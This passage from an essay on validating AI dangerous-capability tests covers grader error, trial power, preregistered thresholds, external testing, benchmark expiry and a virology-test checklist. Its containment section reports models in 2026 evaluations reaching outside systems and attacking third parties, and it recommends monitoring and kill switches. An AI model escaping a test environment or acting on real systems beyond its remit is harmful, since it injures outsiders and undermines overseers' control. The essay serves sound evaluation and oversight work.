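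The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Both figures are valid, but for different users. Someone who can easily check each answer can try many times, while an intruder whose first mistake sets off an alarm may have only one chance. The protocol should set the number of attempts before the test and include the reason it suits the actor.

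The protocol should also report how the score changes as the token budget grows. If the score is still rising at the limit, as it was for Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens, the result is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

During development, the Code (Samwald et al.) lets developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations that need not meet its strictest standards, which are set out in an appendix. This is sensible for frequent checks, but a developer shouldn't later treat a low score from one of them as evidence that a model is safe.

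### Checked grading and logs

Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Business Standard reports that the company's concerns include AI judges that may score longer answers higher, or rate a response containing harmful information as safe because it includes a warning. In an Anthropic benchmark from August 2026, a model judging proposals for safety research agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. Judging proposals is harder than checking whether a program runs, so agreement has to be measured separately for each test.

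Small grading errors have a large effect when successes are rare. If p is the true success rate, s the share of real successes the grader recognises and f the share of failures it wrongly passes, then:

Reported success rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If the true success rate is 2%, a grader that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly passes 5% of failures would report a success rate of 6.7%. Nearly three-quarters of the reported successes would be false. When there are only a few reported successes, people should therefore check all of them, as well as a sample of the reported failures.

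The Code requires developers to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples may help a reader understand the test, but they are too few to find most faults. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five samples would have a 41% chance of including one of those runs, and a 95% chance would take 29 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the Code also calls for any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

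The public sees less, because companies only have to publish summaries of their reports, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Some of this secrecy protects dangerous information or the test questions. But a developer could usually publish how often the graders agreed with experts, and how many logs people read, without revealing either.

### Enough trials for the effect that matters

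Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift studies have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, such as a fivefold gain. This makes missing a real effect the worse error, whereas behavioural science usually gives priority to avoiding false alarms.

The size of the effect a study is designed to detect largely determines how many people it needs. In the laboratory trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. By a standard approximation, a trial with 95% power would need about 53 people in each group to detect a fivefold rise, to 33%, and about 530 to detect a doubling, to 13.2%. The actual groups of 76 and 77 were large enough to detect a fivefold rise but far too small to detect a doubling. A designer who chooses a fivefold rise because it makes the study affordable should say so, since a doubling could easily justify safeguards.

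The protocol should state the effect in percentage points as well, to avoid impossible targets like the fivefold gain in Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trial.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for null results. Researchers decide beforehand which effects are too small to matter, and claim safety only if the data exclude anything larger. The interval around the laboratory trial's pooled estimate ended at 2.62, so it would exclude a tripling of success rates on individual tasks but not a doubling.

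### A reading fixed in advance

Developers often publish scores without saying what they would have done if the scores had been different. Stein-Perlman found this in 2025 reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI said its models lacked dangerous cyber abilities because they did not succeed sufficiently in professional-level capture-the-flag exercises. One of its systems had solved 70% of them, but OpenAI did not say what score would have been sufficient.

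The problem remained in November 2026. In a biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biology threshold, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision.

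A protocol could answer that with a few sentences written before the test:

> If the model scores below A, we will treat the ability as unlikely. If it scores between A and B, we will run a realistic trial before deciding. If it scores above B, we will add safeguards before release. If a trial finds no significant gain, we will keep the safeguards unless the trial's confidence interval rules out a doubling of success.

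A and B should come from the reference models, and the developer should explain any later departure from the rule. New evidence may justify a change, but readers should be able to see that one took place.

The Code requires measurable risk tiers, defined at least partly by capabilities, with at least one tier above the current model. It does not require the cut-off on each test to be public. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes hold preregistered plans in repositories with restricted access. Reviewers could then confirm that a developer had followed its plan, without attackers learning which tasks matter most.

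### Independent repetition

The Code also requires qualified outside evaluators to assess models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: when a model has already been shown to be comparably safe, and when a developer can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get access to material such as the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

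Samwald and colleagues set out protections for outside testing after a model's release. Developers must not train on the evaluators' test material without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

In an essay late in 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Licensing could help ensure that evaluators are competent, but a licensed team given two days and a weak version of the model might still only confirm the developer's own underestimate.

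Repeating a test with the same questions repeats any flaw in them, so another team should also write new tasks from the same description of the target capability. If a model's score falls sharply on the new tasks, the original score probably depended on something peculiar to the old ones. An acceptance procedure should require the repeat test, the new tasks, and an explanation of any large difference between the teams' results.

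### Containment

After the intrusions of 2026, a protocol also has to show that the test won't harm outsiders. According to Ryan, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still needed a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes similar precautions for training. In August, some high-risk training environments were still on hold, awaiting manual review by staff.

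Telling a model that it has no internet access does not stop it from reaching the internet, so staff should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each series of runs. They should also have an automatic way to stop a run, and should search the logs for contact with real systems soon after the runs, rather than months later as Anthropic did.

The Code's security commitment covers theft and unauthorised release of models, not attacks by a model on third parties during a test. Containment can lower scores, because it may remove the internet access a real attacker would have. If the protocol removes that access, evaluators should either limit their claim to models without it or provide a saved copy of the relevant websites.

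### When acceptance should end

Acceptance needs an expiry date, and it should end earlier after events such as a leak of the questions, a pass by a reference model that lacks the ability, or the arrival of a new kind of tool that the test doesn't cover. The Code requires developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and to review their overall safety framework at least every 12 months. If time horizons double every four months, models can handle tasks eight times as long after a year, so acceptance of most capability tests should probably expire sooner than that.

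SWE-bench Verified shows that a widely accepted test can lose its standing. OpenAI released it in 2024 as a set of 500 real programming problems that human developers had screened for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

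The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty. It comes to at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, which is enough to make comparisons between the best models unreliable. A faulty test lowers the score of a model that writes its own correct solution, while a model that remembers the original solution can still pass. A higher score near the top of the scale might therefore reflect better recall of the original solutions.

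Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September, more than six months after the audit. Under an expiry rule, the benchmark's users would have had to show each year that it still worked, instead of relying on it until someone proved otherwise.

Developers also need to stick to such a decision. Stein-Perlman points out that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called its version of LAB-Bench saturated and said the test could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. In its report on the Claude 4 models, the company did not mention this and said only that the models were below the threshold.

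### Trials about twice a year

Revalidating a proxy test each year requires new results to compare it with. The twice-yearly trials that Luca Righetti of METR proposes could supply them. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, so the trials would run separately from releases.

Cost is the weakest objection. Two trials a year at the price of the 2025 laboratory trial would cost $3.8 million, and Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool the money or government institutes could run the trials. Most of the costs are fixed, and he says adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. But comparing models with one another requires more participants, because dividing the same 77 people among three models would give each comparison even less statistical power than the original trial had.

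Speed is a more serious problem. If a trial starts every six months and takes six months to run and analyse, the latest published result will describe models that are six to twelve months old. Righetti mentions a possible remedy, a continuous trial that keeps recruiting participants and gives them new models as they come out. It could also keep some participants on an old model, so that researchers could tell whether better results came from a better model or a more capable group of novices.

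A detailed report on where models help most could guide attackers, but Righetti argues that policymakers can't interpret a trial unless its methods are transparent. One compromise is to publish the design, the success rates and the forecasts people made beforehand, but show the conversations with the models only to vetted reviewers.

There is also a statistical limit to what the trials could validate. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores:

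Uplift = β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + … + βₙ × scoreₙ

The weights, β, would come from past trials. Three years of twice-yearly trials, with one model in each, would provide six results. An equation with six benchmarks could usually fit all six results exactly, even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with uplift. With so few trials, researchers would have to choose one or two benchmarks in advance and see whether they predicted the next trial's result.

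Righetti also limits the proposal to cases where the danger between trials is tolerable. For a model with published weights, the trial would have to come before release.

### A checklist applied to the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's virology test is a good case to try these requirements on because it is better than most biology benchmarks and because researchers have compared models' high scores on it with novices' results in the lab.

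| Requirement | Question to ask | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and path | What would a pass or fail show, and about whom? | Partly met: it measures advice on laboratory problems, not the physical work |
| Prediction | Do scores forecast results on other tasks? | Not shown: one laboratory trial is too few to estimate a correlation |
| Reference cases | Has the test separated models with the ability from models without it? | Partly met: it has expert scores, but no model known to provide uplift at the bench |
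| Elicitation | Did evaluators match a capable user's tools and attempts? | Depends on each run, so every score needs these details |
| Grading and logs | Have people checked the marks and how the model got them? | Mostly met: it has an answer key, but a model with web access still needs a log check |
| Trials | Is the uncertainty small enough for the decision? | Met for scores: 322 questions give about ±5 points at a score of 55% |
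| Fixed reading | Which results lead to which action? | Not met for high scores, which have no agreed meaning |
| Repetition | Have other teams run it and tried new tasks? | Partly met: Zhang and colleagues used it with novices and other biology tests |
| Containment | Could the test harm outsiders? | Low risk: the questions are written, so the main danger is a leak |
| Expiry | When does acceptance end? | For clearing leading models, it should have ended when o3 outscored most experts in 2025 |

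On this evidence, a regulator could accept the test for clearing models that score far below experts after good elicitation, as long as the claim is about people who depend on the model for advice. A high score can justify a realistic trial, and precautions in the meantime, but it can't replace the trial.
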